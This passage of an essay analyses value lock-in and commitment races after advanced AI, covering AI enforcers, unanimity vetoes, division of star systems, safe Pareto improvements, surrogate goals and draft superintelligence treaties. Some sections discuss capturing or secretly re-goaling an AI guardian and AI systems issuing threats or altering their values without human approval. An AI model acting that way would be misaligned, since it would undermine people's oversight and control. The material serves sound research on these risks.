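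Spulber argues in *Unlocking Technology* that users can escape such traps by coordinating. In this example, it would be enough for four countries to switch together. A fifth would then get 70 units by joining them and 50 by staying with the old standard, so the rest would follow. But if each country has built an AI enforcer that holds it to the old standard until all the others have left, no four countries can switch first. Coordination helps actors who stay only because they expect the others to stay, not those who have given up the ability to switch.

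Individuals could also bind one another. Forethought suggests that people who can edit their own minds may come under social pressure to make themselves permanently abhor the views their community rejects. Once most people have done so, anyone who refuses looks disloyal. In this way, a community could lose the ability to change its mind without passing any law.

### Vetoes

An agreement that requires unanimity to amend gives every party a veto. Suppose ten parties consider a revision that would be an improvement, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting it. All ten would accept it only 11 percent of the time. If seven votes were enough, the revision would pass 88 percent of the time.

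Vetoes also block bad revisions. The table compares the good revision with a bad one that each party has a 50 percent chance of accepting.

| Votes needed | Good revision passes | Bad revision passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 9 of 10 | 38% | 1% |
| 8 of 10 | 68% | 5% |
| 7 of 10 | 88% | 17% |

Unanimity makes sense if the original agreement is very good and most proposed changes are harmful, but it is a poor rule for an agreement written in a hurry. Lowering the threshold from ten votes to eight raises the chance of passing the good revision by 57 percentage points and the chance of passing the bad one by about 5.

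These figures depend on the parties deciding independently. If they all responded to the same arguments in the same way, the good revision would pass about 80 percent of the time under any of these rules. It also matters whether a refusal is final. Under a unanimity rule, the good revision would have a 68 percent chance of passing within a century if the parties reconsidered it afresh every ten years. If each party instead had a 20 percent chance of holding fixed values that ruled the revision out, there would be an 89 percent chance that it never passed.

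The parties could try to change the voting rule, but they would usually have to do so under the existing one. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) says researchers have long known of better voting methods than choosing a single candidate, yet major institutions have barely adopted them. It attributes this to resistance from those who benefit from the old rule, because a new one shifts the balance of power. One way to limit the problem is to grant fewer vetoes at the start. Forethought has proposed an international AGI project in which the United States would run daily business and its partners would have a say in only a few decisions.

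### Territory that its owners can defend

If star systems are much easier to defend than to seize, the first division of them could last without any agreement. If ten powers each claimed a tenth of the systems within reach, together they would leave nothing for anyone who came later, even though no single power had claimed them all.

This fixes less than a universal veto does, because each power can still change how it uses its own share. Suppose six of the ten later decide that everyone should give up a tenth of their territory to people born after the division. Those six can each give up a tenth, so the newcomers get 6 percent of the total instead of 10. But the six cannot make the other four contribute, or stop a power from filling its own territory with suffering.

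The division could happen quickly. According to Forethought, a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. Forethought expects the first large-scale settlement only a few years after governments realize it is about to happen.

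The default rule might be what Forethought calls "seizers keepers", under which whoever takes a resource first keeps it. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even inside the solar system, a temporary lead could become permanent. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and a country that captured much of that energy could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them.

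Launch capacity is already uneven across countries. Forethought researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space. The Outer Space Treaty may not prevent this, because it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate it.

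### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders use each period in power to secure a longer one. The phrase compares them to a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back to Earth. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. If this continues, they can hold power indefinitely without ever needing a method that secures it for ever in one step.

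The lengthening periods make very long rule much more likely. Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, however long it lasts. They would have a 35 percent chance of staying in power for ten periods, which total 10,230 years. If they instead faced a 10 percent risk every decade, they would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

The leaders may also come to control more over time. MacAskill imagines a group that at first secures only its own position and later locks in particular laws or values. The whole world might instead agree on a few minimal norms that gradually lead to stricter ones. Society could therefore pass the point of no return before anyone has the technology to make an institution permanent.

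Such commitments could begin in emergencies. Forethought expects new weapons and upheavals from an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. Governments would have good reasons to introduce widespread surveillance temporarily, but it would also help them keep power afterwards.

MacAskill thinks the American founders may have already started such a process. Their constitution helped liberal values survive and gain influence for more than two centuries. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future. The example is speculative and depends on later Americans choosing to preserve those values.

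Some of these arrangements could survive rivalry and drift. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection among immortal institutions would instead keep the future unsettled. Competition could break up a particular arrangement, but Assadi warns in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it can also push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi names three conditions that could each stop such competition: a world government, strong coordination between states, and a strong advantage for defenders. Interlocking treaties could provide the second, and defensible star systems the third. AI enforcers could limit drift by reloading a stored copy of the original system to check that later versions still have its goals. If competition did continue, it might settle the outcome itself, since *MacAskill on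 Value Lock-In* points out that it could make the "fittest" values the most common ones in a stable universe.

### How much a commitment forecloses

Many lasting commitments do little harm. We can judge how much a commitment limits later choices by asking whom it affects, what it fixes, how it can end, and who can end it. It may fix values, institutions or the distribution of resources, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists as separate kinds of lock-in. The table applies these questions to four examples.

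| Commitment | Whom it affects | What it fixes | How it can end | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated retaliation policy** | One state and its rivals, or far more people if it fires | One response | Its owner switches it off, if there is a switch | One government |
| **Split of space resources** | Everyone who might live beyond Earth | Shares | The owners agree to a new division | The current owners |
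| **State ideology enforced by AI** | All citizens, or everyone if the state is dominant | Values | Only with the ruler's consent, if at all | The ruler or nobody |
| **Ban on one technology** | Everyone who might use it | One option | The members repeal it | Member governments |

The state ideology closes off the most options. It determines what people will want, so citizens might never use even a broad right to repeal it. An ideology can also make people want to keep it. In one of Forethought's examples, a person chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire.

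If the ideology is confined to one country, the split of space resources affects even more people, but it leaves the owners free to change their values. However, only the owners can change the split. Those who received nothing have the strongest reason to want a new division but cannot start one. The split would limit later choices much less if its terms reserved a share for later claimants, or let a court that the owners did not control reopen it.

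A retaliation policy normally rules out few future choices, since one government can abandon it on its own and everyone remains free to think and argue. But using it could mean a nuclear war, which could rule out far more than any law. An automated policy with even a small chance of misfiring may therefore be worse than a permanent rule about something less important.

A ban on one technology is usually the easiest commitment to reverse, because people can lift the ban and develop the technology later. Some bans would also keep choices open. Forethought suggests that new space laws could forbid travel beyond the solar system unless there is international agreement, which would delay the division of the stars. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a space treaty passed now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later have helped people write a better one. This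 objection is strong against a treaty that would be hard to replace, but much weaker against a temporary ban.

The details of a ban can change this judgment. Enforcing a ban on something anyone could build at home might require constant surveillance, which could help a government entrench itself. A ban on AI systems that help people examine their values could make its own repeal less likely.

### The lock-in paradox

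If some commitments could end all later choice, people may have to rule them out permanently. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the idea that a society might need to lock in some ideas and institutions to prevent a much more complete lock-in of values. For example, a society that would let a majority vote to abolish all future votes is completely flexible only until such a vote passes. Forbidding that vote removes one option but protects many others.

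MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives a further reason to rule out value lock-in publicly. If everyone knows that nobody will be able to fix the world's values, nobody has to hurry to do it first. Such a guarantee would remove one incentive for a commitment race. But to be credible, the guarantee would itself have to be a strong commitment that covered every powerful actor.

Agreeing on what to rule out may be easier than agreeing on a goal. *Carving up the future* suggests that almost everyone would reject immortal sadistic dictators, a stagnant worldwide monoculture, forcing people to live for ever, and designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. It also suggests that some of these may be less obvious than they look. "Monoculture", for instance, could describe a dictatorship or a world whose people had freely come to agree, and anyone writing a permanent ban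 would have to distinguish the two.

#### Viatopia

MacAskill calls a society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be, a "viatopia". The word means a place one passes through, and Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares it to high ground that lost travellers climb to see where they might go. It contrasts the idea with utopianism, which aims at a particular perfect society, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias often look terrible to later generations, and solving problems one at a time gives little guidance when AI creates many at once.

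The essay provisionally lists things useful for almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe. It adds conditions that help a society steer, including keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time. The last condition is that these structures should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so viatopia contains the lock-in paradox. The "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Toby Ord, is a version of viatopia in which people would use a safe and stable period to work out what the best society would be.

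*Bootstrapping to viatopia* proposes reaching viatopia in small steps. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for one month, which is short enough to keep its lead. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they needed another, and later several more. Similarly, a global convention could have a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and could adopt a temporary one for a year if it needed more time. MacAskill hopes that a little reflection will show people why they need more of it.

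This is meant to be a benign form of lock-in escape velocity. But while rulers who entrench themselves keep the same aim and gain power with each period, a pause does not automatically gain power, and it gives rivals time to catch up. If the parties had a 90 percent chance of renewing a one-month pause each time it ended, the pause would last ten months on average and have only a 31 percent chance of lasting a full year. For short pauses to grow into long ones, reflection has to make renewal more likely each time.

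One reader, Jacob Watts, pointed out that a convention that fixes the rules for a month and then for a year also locks the world in for longer and longer periods. Another, OscarD, worried that people who want fast progress will oppose even a short pause if its supporters openly hope to extend it, though he did not think supporters should hide that hope.

### Values hidden in procedures

A commitment to openness leaves people free to choose their own goals, but it isn't neutral, because no procedure treats all ways of life alike. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* finds familiar liberal ideas in MacAskill's proposals, including free speech, fairly free migration, and charter cities to test different institutions. A guarantee that every child will hear competing views protects that child's later choices but threatens a religious community that survives by raising its children apart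 from the outside world.

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) argues that promoting "morally exploratory" values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, because accepting disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious people too. He also objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. He expects people forced to support ends they find repugnant to be indignant and to resist. If he is right, a guarantee of openness could provoke the conflict that its supporters hope to avoid.

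Deciding what counts as a free choice requires similar judgments. *Questions about value lock in, paternalism and empowerment* asks how anyone could protect "meaningful" choices without first deciding which choices are meaningful. For example, the right to sell oneself into slavery gives a person one more option now, but using it removes nearly all of their later ones.

Even under majority rule, the outcome can depend on who counts as a voter. Forethought notes that if digital minds had the same voting rights as humans, they would soon hold almost all the votes, because they can multiply much faster. A digital population that started at one million and doubled every month would pass ten billion in 14 months. If only humans could vote, they could keep owning digital minds no matter how badly those minds fared. A constitution that permanently fixed either rule would also fix which group controlled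 later decisions.

The objection shows that supporters of openness have to defend values, but some procedures still leave much more room for disagreement than others. A rule that lets a religious community live apart while guaranteeing its adult members the right to leave imposes less on them than an official religion would. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, accepts that openness and flexibility are controversial values that later generations might regret, yet thinks keeping possibilities open is the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. Later generations might also be unable to restore options their ancestors had removed, though they could still close off any that remained.

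#### Who guards openness

A ban on locking in values needs a guardian to enforce it. To stop a superpower or a large AI company, the guardian would need to be stronger than either, so whoever captured it could impose the lock-in it was meant to prevent. A government might capture it by appointing loyal officials, as Honduras's leaders did with their judges, or by secretly changing an AI guardian's goals. The guardian might also come to treat its critics as threats to openness and silence them.

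Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that somebody locks in their values. Over a century, the risk is about 39 percent. A guardian could prevent every such attempt, but if it has a 1 percent chance each year of being captured by someone who would use it to lock in their own values, the risk over the century rises to about 63 percent. A guardian is worth having only if its yearly chance of being captured is lower than the yearly chance of lock-in without it.

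Splitting the guardian into three independent bodies that must all agree to act would make capture harder. If each faces the same 1 percent annual risk and never recovers once captured, the chance that someone controls all three within a century is about 25 percent. But if each honest body has an 80 percent chance of recognizing a real threat, all three would agree to stop it only 51 percent of the time. Anyone who captured just one body could also block the other two from acting.

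## Commitments that leave room for revision

A guardian that can block every dangerous commitment needs a lot of power. Actors would have less need for one if they could deter a rival or secure a bargain without settling the matter permanently. Some designs reduce the damage when commitments clash. Others delay commitments, limit them or provide a way to cancel them.

### Making a clash less costly

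Even very capable agents may make incompatible demands. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, this is because they may start from different beliefs or reason differently when their computing power is limited. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to help them even if they never agree on what is fair.

The idea comes from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which considers people who leave a negotiation to representatives. Each person trusts their own representative's skill but may not know how the negotiation will go. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the people can jointly change their instructions so that nobody ends up worse off than under the original instructions, whatever the representatives would have done under those.

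Suppose A and B each demand 80 of 100 units, and each will set off a doomsday weapon if the other refuses. Both get nothing. Before they bargain, they could agree to keep their demands but to fight without those weapons if the talks fail. If such a fight would destroy 60 units and each side is equally likely to win the remaining 40, each expects 20 units from a breakdown. They could instead simulate the war and honour the result without fighting, which DiGiovanni calls simulated conflict. That would save all 100 units, so each side would expect 50.

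A surrogate goal makes threats less harmful in a similar way. Suppose B threatens to destroy A's power stations unless A pays. A could give its next AI system a new goal of preventing something harmless, such as B displaying a certain pattern on a screen. The system would give in to threats to display the pattern exactly as often as to threats against the power stations. If displaying the pattern takes slightly fewer resources than an attack, B will switch to that threat and gain as much from it as before. If A then refuses to pay, B will display the pattern instead of destroying the power stations.

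#### When both sides would take part

These arrangements help only if the sides don't respond by demanding more. In the original division game, demanding 80 is worthwhile only if the other side gives way more than 62.5 percent of the time. If a breakdown is worth 20 units instead of nothing, that figure falls to 50 percent, so each side has more reason to demand 80. Simulated conflict has an even larger effect. B would rather refuse and expect 50 units than accept 20, so if A had counted on B giving way, it would now expect 50 instead of 80. A would therefore not join unless B bargained as if the war would be real.

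In one version of this condition, which DiGiovanni calls participation independence, each side demands what it would have demanded if the other had not taken part. A stricter version requires each side to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. An AI developer that expects rivals to accept safe Pareto improvements might build a system that demands 60 units from everyone, instead of the 50 it would otherwise have chosen. That system would meet the first version but not the stricter one. Researchers have not settled which version is necessary.

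In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) model players who submit programs that can read each other. Each program works out what would happen by default and, if the result is wasteful, proposes something better for both players. It carries out the proposal only if the other program makes the same one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player prefers to take part. A player loses nothing by being willing to do this, provided it is sure that others will not treat it worse for being willing.

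That condition may not hold. A rival that avoids studying its opponents closely, for fear of being exploited, might demand more from anyone known to accept improvements. The proof also assumes that the players commit independently and that each program can check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, which is hard with modern AI systems.

#### Choosing among improvements

The sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and his co-authors give the example of two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on the slot its user prefers, there is no meeting. The assistants could then have the same dispute over which slot to fall back on.

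The proposed solution is for each program to announce a set of outcomes it would accept, which may depend on the other program's set. The programs then choose an outcome that appears in both sets. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, this guarantees each player at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where no player can do better without another doing worse. This minimum is 1 for each person in the meeting example and 20 units for each side in the division game.

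A side that gives way also gets 20, so the guarantee gives it no reason to refuse a demand it would otherwise have accepted. But two sides that both demand 80 may still waste 60 units, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that nothing better can be guaranteed under their assumptions. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that offering this fallback to everyone encourages aggressive bargaining. He thinks an agent should offer it only to rivals that have not raised their demands because of it.

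#### How an early commitment can rule out an improvement

Developers can accidentally block these arrangements with a sensible safety rule. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, they forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no humans are left to approve them.

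The order of commitments may matter too. A system that sets its demands before adopting a surrogate goal may demand too much, because later threats will target a goal it does not yet care about. If it adopts the goal first, it will take those threats into account when it sets its demands. Hasty commitments could therefore remove an option nobody has thought of, which is one reason the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models make them.

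#### Promises that others can check afterwards

A rival cannot easily verify a surrogate goal, especially if people make the decisions in their heads. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore looks for safe Pareto improvements that require only promises about visible actions. Courts could enforce such promises, or those who break them could suffer damage to their reputations.

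In their main example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both announce, they share control and get 2 each, while if both send navies, the war costs each of them 10. The countries could instead write their choices on paper and reveal them together, having promised to turn each pair of choices into a particular real outcome. Their agreement replaces every payoff *v* with 0.6*v* + 2:

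| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The agreement rescales every payoff in the same way, so each choice is as attractive relative to the others as it was before. The countries can expect to choose as they would have anyway, and neither can end up worse off. The extra value comes from sometimes giving one country the whole seaway. This is worth more than divided control, but neither country could claim the whole seaway alone without international outrage.

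The agreement is hardest to keep when both sides choose their navies. A public lottery would produce an average of −4 only if the outcome were war half the time and shared control otherwise. But if the lottery came up war, both sides would prefer to ignore it. If they expected to ignore it, choosing the navy would be less risky, so they would choose it more often.

No such rescaling can improve the division game. Three of its four outcomes already use all 100 units, so neither side can get more there without taking it from the other. A rescaling must therefore leave the payoffs of 20, 50 and 80 unchanged, and any rescaling that does so also leaves the 0 unchanged. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that an outsider can help. A and B again reveal their choices on paper. If both chose to insist on 80, they preserve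 the 100 units and hand them to an outside buyer, who has paid for this right in advance.

In the symmetric equilibrium of the commitment race, A and B are both bound 36 percent of the time, and each expects 32 units. A buyer who expects the same pattern would pay up to 36 units. At that price, A and B would receive 18 units each, raising each one's expected total from 32 to 50, but their incentives to insist on 80 would not change.

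This works only if the buyer has no influence over the choices and A and B do not commit to a clash beforehand to raise the price. A dispute between two companies could probably attract such a buyer, but a dispute over who controls the world might not, because everyone would have a stake in it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments between the sides make improvements available in many more games but tend to make choosing among the improvements harder.

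### A delay before commitments bind

Two sides often clash because neither saw the other's commitment in time. A "boomerang" protocol would deal with this by making every commitment tentative at first. The name comes from a version of Chicken in which a thrown steering wheel flies back to the driver, who has one last chance to catch it.

The sides would use a shared register, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body, to record when each commitment arrives. Every commitment becomes binding after the same fixed delay. Before the delay ends, the side that made the commitment files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. The side that registered second may make its decision conditional on the first side's, but the first side normally may not do the same.

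Suppose A registers a demand for 80 units, and B registers the same demand a second later, before seeing A's. During the delay, B learns that it was second and files a decision to withdraw if A does not. A keeps its demand, so B gets 20 instead of nothing. The delay also gives both sides time to notice less obvious clashes or find a better deal.

Sealing the decisions prevents a new race. If A could prove before the deadline that it would never withdraw, both sides would hurry to prove this first. To discourage such proof, the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, which makes it risky to show the decision to a rival. A side might get around this by publicly instructing a trusted intermediary to file a particular decision. If the sides use the delay to negotiate, one of them could reject every offer until just before the deadline, when there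 is no time for another.

The protocol still gives 80 units to whoever registers first, so it prevents collisions without removing the reason to hurry. It also works only if the sides do not bind themselves elsewhere. They have the most reason to adopt it while none of them knows who would be fastest. Once one side is sure it can commit first and make the others see the commitment, that side gains very little from the delay.

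### Expiry dates and renegotiation

A commitment can bind firmly for a limited time. Forethought suggests that an early deal between the United States and China could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate the rest later. It cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. The signatories included the review partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would become, and it may have made them more willing to sign.

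But a deadline gives each side a reason to become stronger before it arrives. Suppose A and B share 100 units equally until their agreement expires, and whichever is stronger then will get 80 units under the next one. Each can spend 10 units on becoming stronger. If only one does, it ends up with 70 and the other with 20. If both do, they remain equally strong and end up with 40 each. Each side does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both will spend, even though they would have had 50 each if neither had. Forethought worries that such a race could cause the original deal to collapse before it expires.

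The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens if the parties cannot agree on new terms. If the old terms continue, each party can veto change and the expiry date makes little difference. If the agreement lapses, the stronger party has more to gain by refusing to renew. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on a fallback in advance, such as a short extension of the old terms, but they would have to choose it before knowing whom it would favour.

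### Cancelling unwise deals and limiting what people can pledge

Courts release people from some contracts made under duress, by mistake or on grossly unfair terms, though poor judgment alone is usually not enough. Forethought suggests broader grounds for cancelling early deals about the future. A deal could lapse if it later became clear that one party had seriously misjudged it, based on the information available at signing. The parties could name a future AI model to decide whether that had happened.

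The judge would have to distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. The loser of any large bet has a reason to claim that the bet was foolish from the start, and if judges often accept such claims, nobody can rely on such bets. The winner may also have become powerful enough to influence the judge or replace the model.

If there is a cap on what anyone may pledge, nobody has to decide whose pledges were foolish. Forethought mentions a limit of 10 percent of a person's eventual claim on future resources. In its example of a deal between the United States and China, each country has an even chance of winning, values having no deal as much as a guaranteed 100 units, and would get 5,000 from an equal split. Under a cap that let the winner promise the loser only 1,000, each country would still value the deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000.

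The first tenth provides nearly three-fifths of the gain from an equal split, because a country with almost nothing values extra resources highly. If the deal were capped at a tenth, the winner would also gain less by breaking its promise. But it would control nine-tenths of everything, so the capped deal would do much less than an equal split to prevent one country from dominating the future.

### The terms of proposed AI treaties

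The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works to prevent extinction from AI, has published a complete draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban large AI training runs and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

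The treaty has no expiry date. Its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can amend it by consensus. A technical body can change definitions and methods more quickly unless the council vetoes it. All members meet every three years to review how the treaty is working. A member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The others may still sabotage or attack its AI projects if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

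The treaty therefore treats wanting to leave differently from learning that the ban is no longer needed. It is meant to make leaving very unattractive, but Scher and colleagues suggest that the council might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. However, the treaty contains no automatic test for this, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after the reasons for it had gone.

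Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a narrower treaty that limits the computing power used for training, and proposes giving it an expiry date and an easier exit.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| **How the limits can be relaxed** | The Executive Council agrees | The parties accept conditions that a new organisation proposes |
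| **Notice before leaving** | 12 months | 4 months |
| **Main cost of leaving** | Loss of AI chips, and possible attack | Damage to reputation |

Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre had taken about that long. If a country outside the treaty began building one, members would need to be able to respond before it was finished. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

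Finke's survey of arms-control and environmental treaties found none that specified when success should end the treaty. An expiry date is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of whether AI has become safe, and companies could prepare for a burst of training the moment the limit expires. Ending the treaty when experts are satisfied with progress on safety would tie it more closely to the danger but would give the parties more to dispute. Counting AI accidents would be simpler, but someone who wanted to keep the treaty in force could cause accidents deliberately. Finke therefore wants the parties to restrict training immediately and spend the first five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

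### An exit that pressure cannot open

An easy exit weakens a commitment because a rival can try to force the committed party to take it. Suppose A has bound itself to demand 80 units, but an arbiter may release A if new evidence shows that the demand was a mistake. B gets 20 by giving way. If B holds out, it gets 50 if the arbiter releases A and nothing if the arbiter doesn't, so B should hold out only if it thinks release is more than 40 percent likely.

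A commitment can therefore work even with fairly generous exit terms. If an arbiter releases A 90 percent of the time after a real discovery, but only 10 percent of the time when B merely holds out, B still has good reason to give way. But B can bribe the arbiter, invent evidence or use an AI system to argue its case. If these efforts raise the chance of release without a real discovery above 40 percent, A's commitment no longer works. Rivals can exploit open-minded updateless agents in a similar way.

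A waiting period can help the arbiter distinguish a threat from a sound argument, since a threat made in a crisis may lose its force within a year and a sound argument will not. This favors 12 months' notice over four, but a country whose rival is about to overtake it may not be able to wait that long. It also helps if neither side can appoint or dismiss the arbiter, as politicians could with Honduras's judges.

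The parties could also remove the gain from forcing an exit. If the arbiter releases A from its demand for 80 units, A might get 50 and B might still get 20, with the remaining 30 going to people outside the deal. B then gains nothing by pressing for A's release. But B also has no selfish reason to point out a real mistake, so someone else would need a way to raise it.

A commitment should be harder to leave when wrongly releasing a party would do more harm than holding it to a mistaken commitment. If a wrongful release is nine times as bad, the arbiter should release the party only when more than 90 percent sure that the commitment was a mistake. A ban on dangerous superintelligence might deserve a test that strict, because one wrongful exit could be fatal, while an unnecessary year of restraint mostly delays the benefits. A treaty dividing up the stars should be much easier to revise, at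 least until the first ships leave.
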